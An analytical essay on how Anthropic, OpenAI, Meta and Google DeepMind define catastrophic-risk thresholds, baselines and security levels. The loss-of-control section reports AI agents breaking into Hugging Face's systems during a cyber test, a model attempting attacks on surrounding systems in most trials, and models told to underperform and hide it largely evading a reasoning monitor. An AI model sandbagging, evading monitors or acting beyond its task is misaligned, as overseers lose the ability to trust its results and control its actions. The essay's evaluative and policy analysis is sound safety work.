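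Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a few that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the platforms for a long weapons project, which would have required many conversations over weeks or months. It is weaker evidence against someone getting a single useful answer, because a model chose nearly everything staff read. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably caused no harm but makes other undiscovered gaps more likely.

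The February report did not consider these platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in that month from "very low" to "low". The company raised it because it had misjudged its safeguards, not because the models had changed. Those safeguards had been its main reason for calling the risk from novices very low.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of replacing rare experts.

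*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably has not crossed the upper threshold but criticizes how Anthropic reached that view. Anthropic relied mostly on specialists' opinions of the model's judgment, ideas and technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten specialists, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic sought an outside check of its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons before release, although it had done so for other risks.

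Small panels are a particular problem for the current wording because the threshold compares a model with a few hundred people worldwide, and an evaluator needs access to some of them to know what they would contribute. A direct test would give one team a leading specialist and another team the model, and assign both a harmless project of similar difficulty. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and none of the tests in the February report did this.

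### Stopping a novice and stopping a state

The kind of actor a threshold describes also determines which safeguards a company needs. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, during which classifiers can interrupt the exchanges and the company can close the account. Anthropic also pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a general way around its filters, so that it can fix the weakness.

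A state intelligence service could also steal the model's weights and run the model on its own computers. Anthropic's filters and account bans would then have no effect. The company removed some dangerous material from the model's training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated thief could undo this with further training. The security of the weights is the most important safeguard against such an actor.

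RAND, the American research organization, published a scale for this kind of security in 2024. Each of its five levels describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal hacking groups and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organizations, mostly those of states
5. top-priority operations by the few most capable states

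Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect its weights from most non-state attackers, including criminal groups. The February report excludes from this goal state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. That puts ASL-3 somewhat below RAND's third level. According to the report, defending against the excluded attackers would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

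These exclusions follow from the lower threshold's focus on novices. When Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in May 2025, it explained that the danger from novices comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that failed filters are more likely than theft to cause this. This is mostly convincing, since a state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. But a thief could also publish the weights, which would give every novice access to an unguarded copy, though Anthropic considers this unlikely.

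For the upper threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of RAND's security levels. Its own commitments are less demanding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists at least ASL-3 protections among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic also promised to extend those protections to more uses of its models and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. A model could therefore cross the upper threshold while Anthropic still had no firm commitment to protect it from theft by a state.

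This matters more if the actor is a state program. Anthropic bases its recommendation of the fourth level on the strongest plausible attackers, not on the team in the threshold's definition. Otherwise, a threshold about a team with a few million dollars could seem to require less protection than one about moderately resourced states, which obviously requires protection from states, because most such teams could not steal a model from a well-defended company. The policy mentions states directly only at another threshold, for AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development. Anthropic recommends that developers at that threshold protect against users "backed by top-tier states", but its tests for the threshold currently cover only AI research.

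### The cost of blocking expert biology

Filters meant to stop more skilled actors also block more legitimate research. A novice's request for a known weapon looks different from most legitimate science, but an expert working on a new weapon may ask the same questions as someone developing a vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programs, which access to advanced models could accelerate. States remain a reason for the company's safeguards even though its weapons thresholds no longer name them.

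In February, Anthropic argued that blocking every use relevant to new weapons could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss to society. At the time, its filters mainly covered known weapons.

The company then took an approach close to the one it had doubted, releasing Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This let it offer the model to people in other fields, and it later loosened the restrictions. The release shows that a company can block expert biology for a while and still sell a model. How much harm the block did is unknown, because most of it fell on the scientists who lost access, and nobody has published an estimate of the research they could not do.

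thezvi does not dispute that safeguards have costs, but replies that a company should keep to its thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a rule should not apply. thezvi accepts that Anthropic may relax a rule if it has good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, above all when a decision is pending. The blogger also expects the company to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous, whatever the wording says, and the restrictions on Fable 5 fit that expectation. But a precaution that no threshold requires is one the company can drop without having to show that the danger has passed.

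Anthropic can reduce the filters' burden on legitimate users by giving vetted users more access than the public. In February it allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. It also offers models without the filters to US government users with security clearances, on isolated networks. Vetting works much better for established companies and the US government than for a small laboratory in a country where Anthropic knows nobody. It can also miss a dangerous insider, since Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed this kind of check.

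## Thresholds for new kinds of harm at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerns the development of new weapons, so it is partly a test for new harm. OpenAI reserves its highest level for unprecedented dangers. Meta at first treated a model as critical only if a disaster could not happen without that model, but has since largely dropped this test. Google DeepMind sets its levels by how much harm a model adds, whether or not the harm is new.

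### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

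| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develops ways to exploit them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |

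A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 policy adds that OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

The Critical level covers known disease agents as well as new weapons. A model would be Critical if it could make a regulated agent without human help. Such a model would remove the need for skilled staff, which slowed both the Soviet program and Aum Shinrikyo. The definition does not specify who employs the expert, so it could apply to a scientist in a state program.

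OpenAI uses a broader test of newness to decide which fields to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that older tools could not have caused it at that scale, in that actor's hands or for that cost. By this standard, a nerve agent made by a novice is new, even though governments made the same agent decades ago. "New" can therefore mean new to the world or new to the person doing it, and the second meaning is close to the ceiling test.

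### Meta's uniqueness test

Meta (2025) based its first framework on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a description of how someone could cause a catastrophe. A model met the critical threshold if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Meta would then stop development unless it could reduce the risk. If a model gave significant uplift without enabling the scenario, Meta would rate it high and not release it until it had reduced the risk.

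Few models could cross the critical threshold. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a small group through the same attack. If either company withheld its model, the group could use the other company's, so each could truthfully say that its model was not unique. A model that raised a group's chance of success from 20 to 80 percent might not cross the threshold either, because the attack could have succeeded without it.

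Meta also left itself a way to lower a model's rating. If a model enabled a scenario, the company would look for other obstacles to the catastrophe and add any it found to the framework as new scenarios. The model's rating could then drop to "high". This has some logic, since enabling one step of an attack is not the same as enabling the whole attack, but it let Meta change the threshold after a model had crossed it.

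In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework's main standard is "substantially contribute", which means that the model is a material factor in the outcome. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical threshold, for models whose release would create a risk that Meta cannot mitigate. A model also meets the critical threshold if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

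The new thresholds are easier to cross, but the consequences sound milder. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The consequences changed less than the wording suggests, because the 2025 version already let Meta proceed once it had found adequate mitigations. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the main standard, though "material" is still vague. Meta makes the term more concrete for cyber attacks, where one example of a high-risk result is a complete attack on a realistic corporate network that sets off no alarms.

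Meta's biological scenarios include small cells with low or moderate skill, well-resourced experts seeking a known high-impact weapon, and groups with extensive resources seeking a new one. Anthropic's two thresholds do not clearly cover the experts seeking a known weapon. The new-weapon scenario requires only that the model could "meaningfully accelerate" the work. Meta says it considers state actors, so this scenario could serve as a recipient test.

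### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels by added harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A thousand familiar attacks would count as much as one unprecedented attack if the total expected harm were the same. This measure is close to multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, but it leaves out help to states and wealthy groups.

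Those quantities are hard to estimate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls its harm estimates for these weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to work on first.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical ones. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, explains that these levels help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. The tracked level for weapons covers harm that is "significant but not severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the earlier warning but notes that the framework does not define the boundary between significant and severe harm. A reader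 therefore cannot tell which level would cover an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway.

Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security for models at the critical misuse levels to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level of RAND's scale. It does not recommend stronger security for models that could help with weapons because the people who would gain most from such a model probably could not steal it. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, but expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. The 2017 leak of American hacking tools casts doubt on this expectation because defenders did not adapt quickly enough to prevent the WannaCry or NotPetya attacks.

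An earlier revision shows how much the wording of a threshold can affect a result. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for weapons, but did so after further analysis. By the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, the company had revised its framework to be, in its view, better "calibrated to real world harm". The newer model scored better on some biology tests but did not reach the lower level that prompts a closer look. The revision may have been an improvement, but the two results do not show that the newer model was less dangerous.

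### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI was the first of the three to announce that a model may have reached a level meant for unprecedented dangers. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) rated the company's latest public models High in both cyber and biology. That night, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

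OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected the model's weights better, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It had already paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28.

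This was less than the halt in the 2025 policy, since some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only once it has confirmed a model is Critical. It confirmed Astra's level on September 1, when it also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. But on that reading, a company could avoid any halt by delaying confirmation until its safeguards were ready. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it delayed confirmation for this reason.

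OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its rating in biology and chemistry was High. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have memorized some of them during training. Two longer experiments are more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 AI assistants at once.

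- In a widely used browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release.
- In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges with real software and hardware (38 percent), compared with 34 for the previous model. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

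A model is Critical if it meets either of OpenAI's two cyber conditions. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. But the two long experiments covered one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could argue that the public evidence does not meet that condition. The second condition, carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal, does not require a specific number of targets. Tests like these also tend to underestimate a model, because real attackers can spend longer and try other tools. Treating Astra as Critical was a reasonable precaution, especially since underrating it could have done much more harm than overrating it.

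### Whether Astra can do anything states could not

Leading intelligence services have long been able to find unknown flaws in well-protected software, as the NSA's EternalBlue showed. OpenAI lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios, and states have already done something like the first two:

1. a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, as in WannaCry and NotPetya
2. the disruption of industrial equipment or infrastructure, as at Natanz and in Ukraine's blackouts
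3. a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

Astra did the research in hours and without human guidance, which seems to be new. It is unclear how this compares with a state's best team, because intelligence services do not publish how long such work takes. But people who could never hire that team might be able to use the model, or a later one with weaker safeguards. Astra's ability is therefore new in the "net new" sense, which includes new actors and lower costs. It is much more doubtful that the ability has "no ready precedent". The evidence is more relevant to the ceiling test than to the question of new harm.

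Even on the ceiling test, finding flaws is only part of what states can do. Max Smeets thinks exploits may matter less than people and organization. Astra can also do some of the other work. In Irregular's simulations of long operations, it solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. But the simulations did not include a human agent or spare centrifuges for practice, both of which were used in the Natanz operation.

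Astra could still lead to a new kind of harm through scale. Anyone with enough computing power could run many copies of a stolen model, while a state has a limited number of skilled hackers. If the copies found flaws in hundreds of critical systems at once, the damage could exceed anything a state has caused. OpenAI's experiments do not show whether this is possible. Defenders could also use the same ability to repair flaws first.

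### Testing for harm that has never happened

Cyber ability is unusual because researchers can test much of it directly. They can give the model a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it produces a working attack. A direct test in biology would require making a dangerous new pathogen, which could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

An uplift trial would not help much either. If nobody can cause a new harm without the model, the control group scores zero, and the ratio between the two groups' scores cannot be calculated. There are also no past cases to use in estimating how often people would try or which step would stop them.

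Evaluators can estimate more when they have past cases to study. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging incidents of the previous 15 years. It asked one or two experts per case to estimate the cost of each stage, then estimated how much of the work AI could automate. This method can show how much cheaper a model makes a familiar attack. The company made no numerical estimate for the dangers of AI that automates AI research, because the scenarios were too abstract and had no historical data.

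Developers rely on proxies, which are harmless tasks that require some of the same abilities as harmful ones. OpenAI used four of them to check whether Astra could help design new biological threats. The model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Previous model | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
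| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | not given | 9.40 |

Astra crossed none of the thresholds, and on two of the tests it scored about the same as the previous model. OpenAI says the last three thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, who had no earlier case to compare with.

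The low scores are somewhat reassuring, because a model that cannot predict how changes affect a well-studied protein will probably struggle to design a dangerous one. But the Critical definition concerns an expert working with the model, and no expert took part in these tests. A good virologist might discard the model's bad predictions and use a few good ones. The tests also cover only design, although OpenAI considers the original idea and the laboratory work bottlenecks too.

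Without any past case, nobody can measure how often a proxy test would miss a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model could enable a new weapon. Harmless models fail the proxy test 80 percent of the time, and dangerous ones fail it 10 percent of the time. If the model fails, the evaluator's estimate should drop to about 0.7 percent, but only to about 3.2 percent if dangerous models actually fail half the time. Evaluators can check the failure rate for harmless models by testing some that are clearly harmless, but they can't do the same for dangerous models because no model is known to be dangerous in this way.

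### AI-designed proteins and viruses

Scientists have already used AI to design biological material that does not exist in nature. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two versions of Astra before release. According to OpenAI, they were the first models SecureBio had tested that could produce "designable" proteins within its limits on time and computing. "Designable" usually means that software predicts the protein will fold as intended, not that anyone has made it or that it would do anything useful or harmful.

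Stanford scientists went further. They used AI to design 16 viruses, none of them dangerous to people, and then made them. Both results concern new designs, but a new design does not necessarily create a new kind of harm. A protein unlike anything in nature may have no effect, and a group could kill many people with a disease that doctors have known for centuries. The results show that AI can help with one part of the work a new weapon would require, but not that a model could predict which new design would spread between people or cause severe illness.

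### Whether newness should decide the threshold

The main argument for a newness test is that the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has seen. Hospitals can treat some known diseases, and investigators know what signs to look for, but a new agent might spread before anyone could recognize or treat it. In its framework, OpenAI estimates that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions, and that society would have few safeguards against it. A high threshold also lets a company reserve its most drastic response, such as halting development, for a few models. Meta argued in 2025 that its test would guard against catastrophe without "unduly hindering innovation".

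How much these outcomes matter depends on probabilities nobody knows, as with the new weapon in the invented example at the start. An advocate of a threshold for new harm can reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution when millions of lives are at stake. That supports having the threshold, but not relying on it alone.

A threshold that covers only new kinds of harm can also miss the danger when known weapons become available to many more people. If a model let thousands of novices do what Aum's chemists did, no single attack would be unprecedented, but the total harm could be enormous.

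OpenAI and Meta can answer, largely correctly, that they have other thresholds for known weapons. OpenAI's High level, for example, covers models that could help novices make them. But OpenAI's halt rule applies only at the Critical level. It can release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, however many people the model could help if those safeguards failed. This difference is defensible if filters and account bans reliably stop novices, but much less so if they don't. Google DeepMind's measure, expected harm, treats both dangers alike in principle, but it requires numbers that the company considers highly uncertain.

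### Loss of control

One danger in these frameworks, loss of control, has no precedent in any state program. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with significant real-world impact, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. States have lost control of weapons before, as when NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk, but neither the malware nor the bacteria could understand an attempt to stop it and find a way around it.

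Meta looks for failures in the means of controlling a model, such as the model behaving differently when tested or avoiding the systems that monitor it, and does not try to list every harm that might follow. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models that are aware enough of their situation, and able enough to get around basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

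The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of agents acting outside their assigned task. OpenAI later built tests that gave models a similar opportunity to attack surrounding systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement under those conditions. In a less encouraging experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent with Astra. The result does not show that Astra would do this without being told to, but a model that did could score low on the tests that companies use to rule out new harms.

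## Fixed dates, rival models and public information as the baseline

To set the baseline for a threshold, an evaluator has to specify both the actor and the tools that actor already has. A science graduate, for example, can do more with the tools of 2026 than with those of 2021.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate has a 2 percent chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, 5 percent with the best AI models of 2023, and 12 percent with the best model available to everyone today. A new model raises the chance to 13 percent. That is an increase of 11 percentage points over the first baseline, 8 over the second and 1 over the third, and all three figures are correct. The 11-point increase measures how much AI as a whole has changed what the graduate can do, while the 1-point increase measures what its developer would prevent by withholding the new model.

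### Fixed dates and moving baselines

OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with what they could do using the tools of 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as its example of a baseline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so OpenAI counts nearly everything a modern chatbot can teach as added by AI, while Anthropic treats help at GPT-4's level as something people already had. The difference probably matters little for Anthropic's threshold, since no model of 2023 could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but it would matter more in a test with novices.

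Other companies use a baseline that moves as new tools appear:

| Company | What it compares a model with | How other companies' models enter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 | They can lower the safeguards it requires |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | They can help justify a decision to proceed |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | They can lower the security it recommends |
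| Microsoft | Tools and information available now | Open models are part of the baseline |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | They may be part of the baseline |

If the baseline is set at a fixed date, a company cannot report a smaller increase in danger this year merely because its rivals released strong models last year. The Frontier Model Forum sees two drawbacks: a fixed date ignores changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as the leak of a state's hacking tools, and it could hold a careful developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

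Fixed dates are also hard to test against, because nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group in its laboratory trial, but those participants could still use the videos and websites of 2025. If the newer material helped them, the trial understated what AI adds to the tools of 2021. Evaluators can still run open models from 2023, but the best models of that year were closed, so the open ones recreate only a weaker version of Anthropic's baseline. As the date gets older, evaluators have to guess more about what people could have done at the time.

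### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate a model's capability against a baseline from a fixed date, but they take rivals' models into account when they choose its safeguards. Either company can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without changing its rating.

OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, on three conditions:

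- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". That is a fair reading, though the clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not drop them. The third condition is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. For example, anyone can remove the filters from an open model, so nearly any filter on a closed model would be more protective.

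OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes that judgment, takes into account the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, among other things. The framework does not require the three conditions for this judgment. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements, though the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

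The clause may change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical.

Anthropic's exception was very narrow at first. Williams and colleagues write that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than the rival and to press the US government to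 regulate.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 allows the company to argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If it relies partly on that argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If the argument plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, must also approve it.

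This makes it harder for two executives to relax the rules under commercial pressure. But the procedure sets no maximum risk, so the board and the trust could approve a very dangerous model if rivals' models were dangerous enough. The policy's firm limit is a separate promise by Anthropic to keep at least its current ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

Google DeepMind changed its wording less visibly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier version of its framework allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than widely available models, provided that those models had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues quote, drops that condition and requires only that the other models be publicly available and have weaker security.

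### Why companies want these clauses

A safeguard on one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its contribution in such a situation would be "small". Safeguards also cost money and take time, and filters block legitimate scientists, so a company has reason to ask what benefit they bring.

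Anthropic now argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. By contrast, it describes its previous policy as a promise to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what others did. That description omits an exception the company added in 2024.

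The argument depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe this about itself. Anthropic does accept that a company that is ahead cannot use its rivals as a reason to hurry. It promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But with several developers close together, it may seldom have such evidence.

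### Whether attackers would switch models

In a brief for the research institute GovAI, Williams and colleagues question whether a company could tell when its clause applies. It would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. It would know less about a competitor's model, whose developer may exaggerate its abilities and keep some of its safeguards secret. Commercial pressure would also make it tempting to conclude that the rival is careless.

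This objection is much stronger for closed models than for open ones. Anyone can download an open model, test it and see how easy it is to remove its safeguards. Companies have also occasionally tested one another's closed models, which gives them better evidence than a press release does.

According to Williams and colleagues, even with perfect information, lowering safeguards to a rival's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

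Whether these conditions hold depends on the attacker. A state laboratory or a well-funded group can find the least protected model and run it on its own computers. A novice is more likely to use a famous chatbot and give up when it refuses. The argument for matching a rival's safeguards is therefore weakest for novices, who are the focus of most company thresholds.

Anthropic's misuse cases suggest that even experts do not always switch models. The rocket engineers in Yemen kept using Claude although its safeguards blocked many of their requests. They may have found it better than the alternatives, in which case they had no equivalent model available, or they may have been used to it. The Chinese weapons researcher who ran a second model alongside Claude is a clear exception to the third condition. Each model may have strengths the other lacks, so a rival's unprotected model could make a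 company's safeguards more important.

### Risk creep

A moving baseline can also hide a large increase in total risk. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where several models each add a small amount of risk, none crosses a threshold on its own, and the increases compound.

Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to 10 percent to the risk of the riskiest model already available. If every release adds the full 10 percent, the first raises the risk to 1.1 times the original level, and the second raises it to 1.21 times because its 10 percent is added to the higher level. The risk is about 2.6 times the original after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. Five companies that each made one such release a year would reach ten releases in two years without breaking the rule.

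With a fixed date, the same 10 percent limit would have stopped the second release. A company can also get around a moving limit by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 50 percent to the risk would break the rule, but five releases that add 8.5 percent each would reach the same level without breaking it. A yearly limit on the increase would prevent this, but the companies would have to share it. If each had its own yearly allowance, the total risk would grow faster with every new company.

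The example assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that defenses stay the same. In practice, many releases add nothing to the highest existing risk, and software patches or better vaccines can reduce it. The starting level also matters, since multiplying a one-in-a-billion risk by 2.6 would hardly concern anyone, but multiplying a 5 percent risk by 2.6 would be a disaster. A moving baseline is therefore much safer if somebody also caps the total risk.

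Companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company policies, and every one got less than 25 percent on this criterion. They warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together. A stated maximum would at least make this visible.

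*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers use the two inconsistently. It mainly recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline is easy and would help on its own, since a reader who sees "little added risk" could tell whether the comparison was with a search engine or with a recent leading model. Reducing the total risk is much harder, because no company controls the other companies' models.

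### Risk that no company counts as its own

When each company reports only the marginal risk of its own model, much of the total risk can also go uncounted. Suppose four companies each offer an unprotected model, and an attacker who tries all four has an independent 30 percent chance of success with each. The attacker's overall chance is about 76 percent. If any one company withdrew its model, the chance would fall to about 66 percent, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds only about 10 percentage points. Those four contributions add up to about 41 points, so about 35 of the 76 points do not appear in any company's estimate.

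If the models were perfect substitutes, so that an attacker who failed with one would fail with all of them, each company's marginal risk would be zero, though the attacker's chance of success would still be 30 percent. The calculation is correct for one company acting alone, but it leaves out what the four could achieve by agreeing to protect their models.

Some courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. They might treat AI companies the same way. A company that had adopted a safeguard and later weakened it would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the danger.

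There is also a moral objection, since people do not usually accept that someone may endanger others because a neighbor already does. If one laboratory handles a dangerous virus carelessly, a second does not gain the right to do the same. A defender of marginal risk can reply that the second laboratory adds a separate chance of an accident, while a second chatbot may only give an attacker the same information as the first. This reply works for some kinds of misuse but fails for accidents and loss of control, where each model adds its own danger. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one will escape is almost 2 percent.

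Another reply is that some developers justify working on dangerous AI by their belief that their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, rather than by how small their contribution is. Anthropic's argument about staying at the forefront is similar. This claim about benefits needs its own evidence, and a company cannot establish it by showing that its rivals are dangerous.

### California, the EU and the railways

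When deciding whether a risk is catastrophic, California's SB 53 leaves out information a model provides if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. This baseline has no fixed date, so a newly published textbook becomes part of it. A company can't use the exclusion by showing only that rivals' models provide the same information, which makes the law stricter than OpenAI's clause in that respect.

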